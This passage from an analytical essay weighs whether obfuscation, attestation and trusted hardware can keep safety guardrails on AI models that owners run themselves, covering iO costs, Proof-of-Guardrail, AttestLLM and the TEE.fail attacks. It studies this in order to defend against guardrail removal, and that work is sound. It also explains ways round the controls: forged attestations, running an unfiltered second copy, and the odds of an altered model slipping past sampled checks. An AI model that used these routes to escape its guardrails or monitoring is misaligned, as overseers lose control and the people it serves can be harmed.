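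The theorem rules out a method that works for every program. The program in the proof is artificial, and an obfuscator might in principle protect a language model with a filter. But Bitansky, Canetti and colleagues showed in *The Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input or a Universal Simulator* (2014) that if a weaker kind of obfuscation exists for all programs, some versions of the black-box goal are also impossible for many ordinary cryptographic programs.

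That weaker kind is indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs are the same size and give the same output for every input, an iO method obfuscates them so that nobody with realistic computing power can tell which one an obfuscated copy came from. This doesn't guarantee that any particular secret stays hidden. *On Secure and Usable Program Obfuscation*, a 2017 survey, points out that an obfuscator could satisfy the definition by converting every program into a table of all its inputs and outputs, though the table would be impossibly large for most programs. For efficient obfuscators, Goldwasser and Rothblum proved that iO is equivalent to "best-possible" obfuscation, in which the obfuscated program reveals no more than any other program of similar size that does the same thing.

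The implications for G depend on the knowledge that the policy is meant to protect. If a second model gives exactly the same answers as the first to every permitted request but lacks the forbidden knowledge, then putting both behind the same policy produces two guarded programs that behave identically. If these programs are also the same size, nobody can tell their obfuscated versions apart. A method that reliably extracted forbidden answers from the first would then have to work on the second, which doesn't contain them. This argument requires the second model to exist in principle, but nobody has to build it.

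Such a model is conceivable if the policy protects a few precise facts about a pathogen, but not if it blocks the fraudulent email to 340 customers, because writing that email takes no more knowledge than writing an honest one. For that kind of request, iO gives the developer no reason to expect that the ability will stay out of the owner's reach.

Even perfect black-box obfuscation would preserve every mistake in the policy, because it leaves the program's outputs unchanged. A hosted provider may close the account of a customer who tries a thousand wordings to get around a filter, but the owner of an obfuscated program can try as many as time and electricity allow, and nobody else sees the attempts. Obfuscation would give the developer a filter that the owner can't delete, but none of a hosted provider's other controls.

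### The cost for a language model

For years nobody knew whether iO was possible on assumptions that cryptographers trusted. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, showed how to construct it for all programs of practical size, given four assumptions that certain problems are hard to solve. In their construction, the obfuscated program's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the original's size.

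An obfuscated program can be too large to use if its size grows as a high power of the original program's size. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes an early line of constructions in which a program of size s produced an obfuscated program whose size grew as s^10.92, later reduced to s^5. If gpt-oss-120b counted as only one unit per parameter, s would be 116.8 billion and s^5 would be about 2 × 10^55, compared with roughly 10^50 atoms in the Earth. This estimate ignores constant factors and understates s, since every multiplication requires many elementary logic operations.

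Later constructions are more efficient, but none is close to efficient enough for a language model. The construction by Jain and colleagues has general polynomial overhead, far from the near-linear growth that would make it practical. Diamond iO, from 2025, uses simpler matrix operations in place of some computationally heavy encryption steps. Its overhead grows only linearly with the length of the input, but its total size is still polynomial in the size of the program. Even if the total size grew only as the square of the program's size, at one byte per unit the obfuscated model would occupy about 14 billion terabytes.

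A developer could obfuscate only the policy and the key, which are small. The program would then have to pass the decrypted weights to an ordinary runtime, where the owner could copy them.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In late October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. According to ETH, there is a constant ε > 0 such that no algorithm can solve every case in time 2^(εn).

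Since iO also depends on some problems being hard, the refutation could have undermined it. It doesn't, because iO needs much less hardness than ETH asserted. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take time

2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n, which is enough to refute ETH. But for large enough n, it stays above n^0.9, n^0.99 and every other power n^c with fixed c < 1. Brunner and colleagues therefore consider the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an older and weaker conjecture from 1990, still plausible.

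Jain and colleagues assumed "subexponential hardness", meaning roughly that no attack succeeds in time 2^(n^ε) for some ε above zero, which may be small. If n = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.5, for example, the problem must resist attacks with an exponent of up to 1,000. The new algorithm's exponent is about 700,000, leaving out its unknown constant.

The algorithm applies most directly to one of the four assumptions, that a certain simple pseudorandom generator exists. Each bit of the generator's output depends on a fixed number of bits of its secret seed, so finding the seed is the same type of problem as 3-SAT. The refutation shows that an attacker can eventually do better than exponential time, but it does not rule out subexponential hardness for the generator.

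Follow-up work affects two of the other assumptions, one of which concerns pairing groups, a kind of elliptic-curve group. In *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, kjfriedo reports that researchers in Bochum used the refutation to attack the main hard problem in elliptic-curve cryptography in time 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), where b is the number of bits in the underlying prime. That exponent is again nearly proportional to b. For large b, cryptographers have long known a faster attack on pairing groups, and they already allow for it. Its exponent grows roughly as the cube root of b.

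The other assumption is that it is hard to solve learning with errors, the problem of recovering a secret from equations with small random mistakes in them. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), a note that the cryptographer Nigel Smart produced with ChatGPT, derives a conditional attack, mainly on structured versions of the problem, that would help only at astronomical sizes. The assumption matters less now because Jain, Lin and Sahai dropped it from a later construction, *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from LPN, DLIN and PRGs* (2022).

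None of the published algorithms is usable at a realistic size. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. The proved bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best earlier method only from about 2^420 clauses in one standard case, even with the improvement in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026). That is around 10^126 clauses, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

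Elliptic curves are the most uncertain part. kjfriedo reports that the US National Security Agency is keeping only curves larger than P-256, a common standard, and suggests that the new attacks may be the reason. But when Kanno (2026), in *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か*, applied one of the published methods to P-256, a single stage took far more work than the best existing attack. Kanno therefore saw no reason to lower the curve's estimated security. A better attack on pairing groups would force indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) to use larger groups and even more computation, and a sufficiently fast attack would break these constructions. *Praxis* (2026), a cryptography paper from November, still describes obfuscation as existing "under well-founded assumptions", though only in passing. For an owner with a language model, iO required too much computation to be practical before the refutation, and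 it still does.

### How long earlier locks lasted

In the 1990s researchers worked on mobile agents, programs meant to travel between computers to do errands such as comparing prices and signing an order. The computer that ran such an agent could read its secrets or change its code, much as the bookkeeping firm can with its own agent. When Sander and Tschudin (1998) wrote *Protecting Mobile Agents Against Malicious Hosts*, researchers generally believed that only tamper-resistant hardware could keep the agent's computation private.

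Sander and Tschudin showed that a mobile agent can have its host evaluate a polynomial without revealing the polynomial to the host. The host works with an encrypted version of the function and produces an encrypted result, which the agent's sender decrypts later. This suits a sender who wants the result back, but an owner who wants to read a model's answers would have to send each one to the developer for decryption, so the limit would depend on a party outside the machine. Other researchers proposed scrambling an agent so that it would stay secret just long enough to finish its task, but it was unclear whether anyone could calculate how long the secrecy would last.

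White-box cryptography tries to hide a key in software that an attacker can inspect completely, which an encrypted-weights program must also do. Researchers published the first white-box version of AES, the standard encryption method, in 2002. Two years later, others showed how to extract its key in about a billion (2^30) steps, a small job for a desktop computer. In a public contest in 2017, participants broke all 94 entries, and the strongest lasted 28 days. The organizers set out to attract skilled attackers, so a commercial product might last longer if no one with those skills cares enough to attack it.

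Copy protection has lasted longer in some cases. Film studios began selling encrypted DVDs in 1996, and programmers released software that decrypted them in 1999. A delay like that can earn back the cost of the protection, because films and games make much of their money soon after release. It is less useful for a dangerous model, because the harm can continue for as long as people use the extracted weights. It still helps if defenders use the time, for instance to fix software flaws the model can exploit, or if a better model has made the old one uninteresting by the time the protection fails.

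Stable Diffusion, an image generator released with open weights in August 2022, is the closest precedent for a safety limit. It came with a safety checker, a separate program that examined each finished image and withheld those it classified as explicit. The checker was optional and the weights were public, so it hardly delayed a hostile owner.

The developers had nevertheless obscured how the safety checker worked, publishing the forbidden concepts only as lists of numbers, without the corresponding words. Rando, Paleka and colleagues reverse-engineered it by October 2022 and found that it was designed to block sexual content but not violence or gore (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022). In *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), a public exercise in finding harmless-looking prompts that lead to unsafe images, the checker flagged only 40% of the images that people had marked as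 unsafe. Many of those images were of kinds it was never designed to catch, so the 40% figure understates how well it detected the content it was built to block.

The secrecy mainly affected owners who kept the checker on. Someone building a picture tool for schools could reasonably have assumed that a "safety checker" would block gore, and the documentation gave little reason to think otherwise. Owners also had few alternatives. *DiffGuard* (2024) reports that this was the only open-source checker made specifically for this type of image generator. Rando and colleagues concluded that developers should publish and document their safety measures in full, so that users can find the gaps and help close them.

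## Attestation: proving to an outsider what is running

Attestation, unlike code signing, can show an outsider what an owner is running. Hardware in the owner's machine signs a statement about which program the machine has loaded. The outsider, called the verifier, checks the statement and decides how to act on it. A client of the bookkeeping firm could use attestation to check whether the firm's agent runs the filter the firm advertises.

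*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force overview by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, divides the outsider's job between a party that examines the evidence and a party that acts on the result. One organisation can do both, as the client would here.

### The procedure

The program usually runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine is not supposed to be able to read or change. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the steps for a public program f that takes an input x and returns a response r:

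1. The TEE loads f and computes a hash of it, the measurement m.
2. The program runs on x, produces r and computes a second hash, d = Hash(x, r).
3. The hardware puts m and d into one document and signs it with a key that never leaves its protection. A certificate from the chip's maker or the cloud company vouches for the key.
4. The verifier checks the signature against that certificate, compares m with the value it expects, and hashes x and r to see whether the result equals d.

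The verifier can compile the public source code of f and hash the result to get the expected m. If m matches, the verifier knows which code ran, and that code always computes d from the real input and the real response. The verifier can therefore detect whether the owner has edited the filter, because m would not match, or shown the client a different response, because the check on d would fail.

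An attestation can also be genuine but old. To rule this out, a verifier can send a nonce (a random number used once), which the hardware includes in the signed document. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a valid signature, a matching measurement and a fresh nonce together show that the remote machine launched the approved software in a genuine TEE. They don't guarantee that nothing has changed since launch. Birkholz and colleagues note that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence, so a verifier has to decide how recent the evidence must be.

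Attestation differs from an ordinary check because the hardware signs the result. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes refusing to run an agent if its model, tools or system prompt differ from the approved versions. In the paper's simulation, the comparison runs in the same process it protects, and nothing signs the result. Such a check could catch a careless change on the bookkeeping firm's server, but the firm could edit the check like any other guardrail. It couldn't forge a hardware signature unless someone extracted the signing key by physically attacking the chip.

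### What a matching measurement means

A hash identifies a program but doesn't show whether it is harmless. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as "code identity, not benignity". Seeing the expected m is useful to a verifier only if somebody has audited the source code and can rebuild exactly the same program from it.

A small program is easier to audit. Xie and colleagues built a relay that carries requests between agents and hosted models, and kept the part that handles readable text to 851 lines. The relay comes much closer than most guardrails to meeting Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to verify. In a pilot test, the researchers planted ten violations of the relay's rules in the code. One ordinary coding agent found eight of them and another found all ten. Violations that a dishonest author had tried to hide might be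 harder to find. If the measured program includes a large classifier, attestation can prove which classifier is running but doesn't make it easier to audit.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for AI agents on shared supercomputers that attests what an agent does as well as what it is. The system certifies whether the agent's observed actions stay within limits derived from its authorised job. A bookkeeping agent's limits might allow invoices and forbid mass announcements of new bank details. Those limits would stop the fraudulent email to 340 customers, but they would also stop an honest version of it.

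### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues designed Proof-of-Guardrail for people who use an agent that someone else runs. The agent's developer claims to apply a particular public guardrail but may skip it or run a weakened version, through negligence or malice. The bookkeeping firm would be in the developer's position if it let clients use its agent through a website.

In this system, the measured program f contains the guardrail and its settings. All of the agent's inputs and outputs go through f, as do its tool calls if the guardrail covers them. The hardware measures f before the developer loads the private agent, so users can verify the guardrail without seeing the developer's prompts. Jin and colleagues built a version for OpenClaw and connected it to the chat app Telegram, where anyone talking to the agent could ask for an attestation.

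They then simulated three kinds of cheating by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation in 100, and the agent's response in another 100. Verification caught every alteration. This confirms that the software performs the checks correctly, but it doesn't measure how hard the system is to attack, because a correct hash or signature check should catch such changes every time.

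Running in the TEE made the guardrails and the agent's responses about 25% to 38% slower. Producing an attestation took another tenth of a second, and checking one took about five milliseconds. The TEE server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that can run OpenClaw, mainly because the whole guardrail system has to fit in the TEE's memory. Running all month, the two would cost about $140 and $8, a difference many businesses could afford.

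Jin and colleagues ran the experiment in an enclave (a TEE) on a server rented from Amazon Web Services, which measured the program and protected the signing key. The agent used GPT-5.1, a hosted model. The developer therefore held neither the hardware nor the weights, and couldn't have opened the computer to attack it. The bookkeeping firm keeps its server in its own back office, so the same procedure could work there only if the chip can keep a key secret from its owners, which Jin and colleagues didn't test.

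Jin and colleagues mainly warn that, even if the hardware is sound, nobody should interpret or advertise proof that a guardrail ran as proof of safety. One of the guardrails they tried, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe content in their test, and 41% of the content it flagged was safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and find ways to get harmful responses past it. A flaw in f might let the private agent bypass the guardrail, so they suggest restricting what the developer loads later to prompts that can't execute code.

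The Telegram version leaves x out of the hash d, so the attestation covers the agent's response but not the question that prompted it.

If the bookkeeping firm used this system to send the fraudulent email, a content filter would probably pass it, and the attestation would be genuine. Recipients would have proof that the filter had run, and some might trust the email more because of it.

### AttestLLM and the device maker's check

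*AttestLLM* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a device maker who wants only approved models to run on its products. The device itself checks the model. If the model fails, the device stops it and resets.

The maker first adjusts each layer of the approved model so that certain secret inputs produce a secret pattern, called a watermark. While the model is running, the TEE periodically tests a few randomly chosen layers for their watermarks. Zhang and colleagues tried this on six models with 1 to 15 billion parameters. All the watermarked models passed, and their output quality barely changed. The checks made the models 8% to 9% slower on average. Running a whole model inside the TEE took roughly six to seven times as long as running it normally.

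Because each round tests only some of the layers, an altered model can pass by luck. If a model has M layers, someone has altered t of them, and the TEE samples k layers in each of n rounds, the probability of evading every check is

P = [(M − t choose k) ÷ (M choose k)]^n.

The numerator counts the samples that contain no altered layer, and the denominator counts all possible samples. Suppose a model has 32 layers, of which 4 are altered, and the TEE samples 4 per round. There are 20,475 ways to choose 4 layers from the 28 unaltered ones and 35,960 ways to choose 4 from all 32, so a single round misses the alteration with probability 20,475 ÷ 35,960 ≈ 0.569. The probability that ten rounds all miss it is 0.569^10, or about 0.36%. With one round every 100 tokens, ten rounds take 1,000 tokens, a fairly short conversation. If only one layer is altered, the probability of missing it is still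 26% even after ten rounds, and it takes about 50 rounds to bring that down to 0.13%.

The formula accounts only for luck in the sampling. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't tamper with the TEE and that the operating system is trustworthy, since it has to report which parts of memory hold the model. The attacker they considered is someone such as a reseller, who has access to the device between the factory and the customer. An owner who can install a different operating system may break the assumption that it is trustworthy, and passing the check might then be no evidence of which model the owner is using.

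The device verifies the core of its operating system at start-up, so the maker could prevent this by locking the device against its owner, as many phone makers do. AttestLLM might constrain the owner of a locked phone, but the bookkeeping firm chose the operating system on its server and can replace it.

A watermark also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all of a model's parameters, every layer failed the check. A firm that retrained an approved model this way to handle local tax forms would probably find it blocked, just as if the firm had removed the model's refusals.

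### Something to withhold

Attestation does not itself prevent an owner from running a different program. The bookkeeping firm can delete the filter and keep working, but it can no longer produce a valid attestation. Schoen (2003) described this effect when the technology was new, in *Trusted Computing*, an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Owners remain free to alter their software, but other computers may then refuse to deal with them. Attestation therefore binds an owner only if a verifier who refuses is withholding something the owner wants.

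In examples from Birkholz and colleagues, a bank's computer might refuse to transact with a system that can't show it is in a good state, and a healthcare system might refuse to send it patient records. They also describe a manufacturer that might withhold a machine-learning model, or the key to an encrypted one, until the customer's device passes attestation. In their scheme the verifier treats a machine as non-compliant by default, so an owner gains nothing by declining to attest.

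Releasing the key only to an approved program with fixed limits would help a developer keep unpublished weights inside that program. This can't help with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are already public.

The deterrence condition can include this. Let W be the value to the owner of whatever the verifier withholds, over the same period as the other quantities. Removal is then deterred when

C + pL + W > V.

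In the earlier example, removing a control was worth $5,000 a year to the firm (V) and cost $1,200 (C). On a server that nobody inspects, p is close to zero, so attestation keeps the control in place only if W exceeds $3,800. If clients who insist on attestation bring the firm $10,000 a year in profit, W is $10,000 and the firm keeps the control. If no client asks for attestation, W is zero and the firm removes the control, however good the hardware is.

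The owner's next-best alternative limits W. Suppose the firm's mail provider accepted bulk email only from attested agents. The firm could switch to a provider that didn't require attestation, so it would lose only the difference in value between the two services, plus the trouble of switching.

An owner may also be able to avoid the loss by running two systems. The firm could keep an attested agent for its clients and run a second copy of the model, without a filter, on another machine. Every attestation from the first machine would still be true. W therefore counts only for actions that have to go through the verifier. The unfiltered copy could write the fraudulent email but couldn't send it through a provider that demanded attestation. If the owner wants only the text, such as instructions for making a weapon, no verifier is involved, so attestation doesn't restrict the owner.

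The verifier also has to check the attestation before sending any data, because a client who checks afterwards has already given the data away. In the relay that Xie and colleagues built, the client's software sends a request only after the attestation has passed. Users of Proof-of-Guardrail normally check a response after they receive it, so they can withhold only their trust in the answer and their future business. Jin and colleagues expect that to be enough to persuade some honest developers, who would pay for attestation to win customers. It is a weaker deterrent to a dishonest developer, who may need to deceive each customer only once.

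### Phones and online games

Two industries already use attestation against the owners of ordinary devices. Google offers one version to Android app developers. Android Developers' *Integrity verdicts* explains that an app can request a report on the phone it is running on. On Android 13 and later, a passing report requires hardware-backed proof that the phone's start-up program is locked and its operating system is a certified one from the manufacturer. The report also covers whether the app matches the version on Google's store, and includes a hash or nonce that ties it to one request. The app's own server then decides what to do. A bank, for example, could refuse to open an account page on a phone that fails.

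The other example is Call of Duty, a series of online shooting games in which some players use cheating software. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) explains that cheats could fake the result of a check run on the player's own computer, so the company would have Microsoft's servers validate the settings remotely. The computer needs a security chip called a TPM and a feature called Secure Boot, which restricts what software can load at start-up.

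According to Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026), players whose computers fail attestation can still run the game. Since June 2026, however, they have been limited to one mode in each of the two current games, where they can play only with others who failed, not with people on compliant computers or consoles.

Attestation suits multiplayer games unusually well because a cheat is useful only in a match against other people, and Activision controls the matches. A player gains little by keeping a second, unattested computer for cheating. An owner who wants harmful text from a local model is in a much better position, because the text is useful without anyone's permission. The closest AI equivalent to a match is an action on someone else's system, such as a bank payment.

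Neither precedent provides good evidence of how much attestation achieves. Activision's *Ready for Launch* (2025) reports that nearly 99% of matches in a public test were free of cheaters, but that figure is for the company's whole anti-cheat system before remote attestation was added. In 2026 players claimed to have found a way around the remote check. According to Techopedia, Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

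The checks also exclude honest people. Activision acknowledges that some computers fail the checks because of faults in their hardware or firmware, including certain versions of the chip-maker AMD's TPM software. Activision can report these faults, but the manufacturers have to fix them. If a bank relied on a similar check for AI agents, a faulty update from a company the bookkeeping firm had never dealt with could stop the firm from paying its suppliers.

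### The objection from owners' freedom

Schoen objected to attestation because it can treat a computer's owner as the attacker. Without attestation, a website or server can't reliably tell what software a visitor is using, and Schoen argued that this uncertainty protects people. For example, when Microsoft's MSN site briefly turned away other companies' browsers, users got in by setting their browsers to identify as Microsoft's. Attestation would have prevented this, and it would let a company with enough market power require its own software for reasons unrelated to security, such as making people watch advertisements.

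Defenders of the technology replied that attestation was voluntary, since owners could switch the chip off. Schoen answered that people can't freely refuse if refusing cuts them off from services they need. The condition above supports Schoen, because a large W makes attestation both effective and hard to decline.

The current dispute over GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, is an example of this. Phones running GrapheneOS work, but they can't make contactless payments with Google Wallet. Keverenge (2026), in *GrapheneOS calls out Google over the shortage of Google Wallet alternatives*, reports that the project calls Google's test a "phony security check" that accepts phones that haven't had a security update in over ten years. Google's documentation partly supports this complaint. On Android 12 and earlier, even the strictest verdict doesn't require a recent update, though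 on Android 13 and later it requires one from the past year.

How much these restrictions affect owners depends on the alternatives. According to Keverenge, GrapheneOS users in much of Europe can pay with other apps, but those in North America, about 35% of the total, have few options. Banks have also used such restrictions. *GrapheneOS isn't pulling any punches in its beef with Revolut* (Horne, 2026) reports the project's claim that the finance app Revolut was shutting out GrapheneOS users while still supporting Android 9, released in 2018.

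GrapheneOS accepts some forms of attestation, and much of the dispute is about who decides which systems are approved. Its *attestation compatibility guide* asks app developers to use Android's standard hardware attestation and add the project's signing keys to their approved lists. The project rejected a European alternative to Google's system because phone makers would decide what to approve, according to PiunikaWeb's *grapheneos calls on privacy focused app developers to boycott european unified attestation* (2026).

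The same problem would arise with AI agents. If the bookkeeping firm fixed a bug in its filter, m would change, and a verifier that accepted only the official version would reject the safer one. The verifier could accept several versions, but someone would have to audit each one. Small developers and owners who modify their own software would probably wait longest for approval.

Schoen proposed a remedy called Owner Override, which would let an owner who is physically at the computer deliberately produce an attestation describing any software the owner chose. A virus couldn't do this, so attestation would still reveal changes that the owner didn't know about. A company could also still check its employees' computers, because only the company, as owner, would have the override. Schoen wrote in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies developing the technology had so far resisted the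 idea.

Schoen admitted that Owner Override would make it impossible to use attestation against cheating in online games. It would cause the same problem for attesting AI safety controls. If an outsider hijacked the bookkeeping firm's agent and replaced its filter, the clients could still find out. But if the firm's director removed the filter to send the fraudulent email, the director could use Owner Override to attest falsely that it was still there.

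## Trusted hardware in the owner's hands

An attestation from the bookkeeping firm's server can be trusted only if the firm can't extract the signing key from the chip. Intel, AMD and other chipmakers sell processors that hide a program from the rest of the machine, and a developer could use one to ship a model whose guardrail the owner can't delete. But these processors were designed mainly for data centres, where someone trying to extract the key usually doesn't have physical access to the server.

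### How a TEE shuts out the rest of the machine

An owner who administers the operating system can normally read the memory of every program. With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor sets aside regions of main memory and blocks access to them from outside the TEE, even by the operating system (Sakurai, 2026, *TEE Anchor*). Many designs also encrypt these regions with an engine inside the processor.

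Intel's SGX, an early design, protects part of a single program. Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA protect an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. This suits language models because a developer can put the runtime, the guardrail and the weights in one protected virtual machine without rewriting much code. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing extends the protection to graphics processors, which do most of the computation for a large model.

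Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes a TEE as separating who runs the chip, who secures it and who controls the data. Usually a cloud company runs the chip, a processor maker secures it, and a customer controls data that the cloud company can't read. If a developer wanted to bind the bookkeeping firm, the firm would run the chip and the developer would control the data, in this case the weights.

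### Releasing the key to an approved program

Encrypting the weights achieves little if the key ends up in memory that the owner can read. With a TEE, the developer can hold the key back until the hardware proves which program will receive it:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and distributes only the encrypted file.
2. The owner's machine starts the developer's program, which contains the runtime and the guardrail, inside a TEE. The program creates a pair of cryptographic keys there, one public and one private.
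3. The hardware signs an attestation covering the program's hash and the public key.
4. The developer's server checks the attestation. If the hash is that of the approved program, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the public key and sends it.
5. The program uses its private key to recover the key to the weights. It decrypts the weights in protected memory and answers requests only through the guardrail.

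If the firm deletes the guardrail, the hash changes and the server doesn't send the key, so the firm can't use the model. In the condition C + pL + W > V, W is now the value of the model itself, minus the value the firm could get from the next-best one. The developer also regains some of the control that a hosted provider has. If the program discards the key at each shutdown, it has to request the key again at each start, and the developer can refuse a customer who has broken the terms or a version with a known fault.

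The guardrail still covers only what passes through the protected program. It can stop the program from writing the email about a new bank account, but once the text leaves the program, the firm's ordinary mail software can send it to all 340 customers.

This scheme can't work if an unencrypted copy of the weights exists anywhere else, which rules out gpt-oss-120b and every other open-weight model. Even if the weights are secret, an owner who wants a locked model's hacking ability without its guardrail can wait about half a year and download a comparable model, provided open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking skill.

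The hardware also has to resist every owner who holds it, because one owner who extracts the weights can publish them for all the others. Suppose N owners have the locked model and each has an independent probability q of extracting and publishing the weights within a year. The probability that the weights are still secret at the end of the year is

(1 − q)^N.

If q, the chance that a given owner extracts the weights, is 0.1%, the weights stay secret with a probability of 95% among 50 owners, 37% among 1,000 and less than 1% among 5,000. These figures generously assume that each owner's chance is independent, but a published attack raises q for everyone at once. A developer might reasonably rely on such hardware for a few dozen vetted customers, but hardly for a mass-market product.

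### TEE.fail

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the TEEs in current server processors. They report that the equipment cost less than $1,000 and that computer hobbyists could assemble it from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of a comparable set-up at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, and the owner of a server in a back office has both.

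The researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel machines whose status was fully up to date. With one of these keys, they could sign a false attestation for any program, on any processor. The attestation would pass verification even though the protected program wasn't running. They also extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, which have a feature meant to stop earlier attacks of this kind.

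After breaking the main processor's attestation, the researchers could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This defeated NVIDIA's attestation for graphics processors, although they don't report extracting any key from an NVIDIA chip. They passed NVIDIA's check while running two applications without TEE protection, one of which was a front end for a language model. A developer who released a key based on that check would have sent the weights to an unprotected machine.

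The researchers also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain system with a market value of about $57 million, in which every validating machine keeps a copy of the same master key in a TEE. They obtained the key by attacking a single machine, which broke the confidentiality of the whole network. Encrypting a model's weights separately for each owner would avoid a shared key but wouldn't help much, because every file would contain the same weights. Giving each customer slightly different weights might let the developer trace a leak, which would raise p, the chance of being caught, but nobody could recall the leaked copy.

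C, the cost of removal, can be substantial even when the equipment is cheap. If the work took a skilled person 100 hours at $80 an hour, both invented figures, C would be $9,000 including the equipment. That is about seven times what Anthropic estimated an experienced team would spend on processors to strip the refusals from GLM-5.3. It would deter the bookkeeping firm, for which removal was worth $5,000, but not a group that valued an unrestricted copy of a leading model at a million dollars.

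### What the chipmakers promise

Intel and AMD don't dispute the results. In its announcement *TEE.fail* (28 October 2025), Intel kept to its earlier position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. It listed its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected. Two earlier attacks, Wiretap and Battering RAM, had applied to the third generation. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations.

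*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, explains this position. The design assumes that a cloud company's software can't be trusted but that the company, as the physical host, won't attack the hardware. The primer treats TEE.fail as confirmation that physical attacks belong outside the threat model. This is sensible for cloud computing because a large cloud company has guards and would lose far more than one customer if anyone caught it tampering with its own servers.

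Schneier disagrees, writing that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel and AMD have the better case about what they promised, since both had excluded such attacks in documents published years earlier. But many people use TEEs as though they protected against physical attacks, which supports Schneier's complaint. Chuang and colleagues found blockchain projects that admitted any machine with a valid attestation, wherever it was and whoever owned it. A developer who shipped a locked model to the bookkeeping firm would rely on the hardware in the same way, even though the firm would be the physical host, the one party that AMD's design requires everyone else to trust.

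### Fixes and later attacks

The weakness is in the part of the processor that encrypts memory, so a microcode update (a change to the processor's built-in instructions) can't fix existing chips, as Intel has indicated. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. An older version of SGX for personal computers, which Intel has discontinued partly for performance reasons, had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte with weaker encryption. Sakurai concluded in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was "not realistic as of 2026".

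Some later attacks don't require opening the machine. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which let them forge attestations for any firmware version. A verifier therefore can't exclude forgeries from those chips by requiring the latest firmware. It would have to reject the whole generation, including machines whose owners have done nothing wrong.

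Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German institute CISPA and Google reported a less severe problem in Intel's TDX that could let a malicious cloud host infer sensitive data from protected virtual machines. Intel replied in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing software for TEEs. A developer of a locked model would have to follow that guidance throughout the runtime.

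The main response to physical attacks has been to check who has the machine. In Sakurai's system, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages, and a verifier checks the certificate along with the attestation. This adds about five milliseconds. Intel now offers a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD lets cloud companies sign attestations with a key tied to the company. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of processors and their locations. A member may visit a machine before the group adds it.

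These checks help a customer confirm that a server is in a guarded data centre. They can't constrain an owner, because Sakurai assumes that no attacker can physically reach the organisation's machines. A certificate from the bookkeeping firm would prove that the firm owns the server, which is what worries the developer. The developer could instead insist on a server in an approved data centre, but the firm would then be renting a machine that someone else holds.

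### Which machines could run a locked model

The hardware also limits who could use such a scheme. The older SGX could protect at most 512 megabytes of memory, and even the smaller gpt-oss-20b needs about 32 times that. At half a byte per parameter, a model of about a billion parameters would fill the 512 megabytes, with no room left for anything else.

Many phones and small devices have the same problem, because their makers built the protected area for things like passwords and payment keys and gave it little memory. Arm's CCA could eventually protect whole virtual machines on such devices, but Sakurai had to test on an emulator because no production hardware was available. AttestLLM checks samples of a model from inside the TEE, but this doesn't solve the problem because the owner can copy any weights that stay outside.

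Ordinary desktop computers are no better. Intel's server TEEs require at least eight memory modules, but a typical desktop has only two or four slots. NVIDIA introduced Confidential Computing on its data-centre processors, and the gaming cards many people use to run local models have generally lacked it. The bookkeeping firm might qualify if its 80-gigabyte graphics processor is a recent data-centre model and its server has a suitable main processor, but a hobbyist with a gaming card almost certainly wouldn't.

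### Operating licences that expire

Locking the weights doesn't help with models that are already public, but a limit built into the chip might, because even a model with no safeguards needs hardware to run on.

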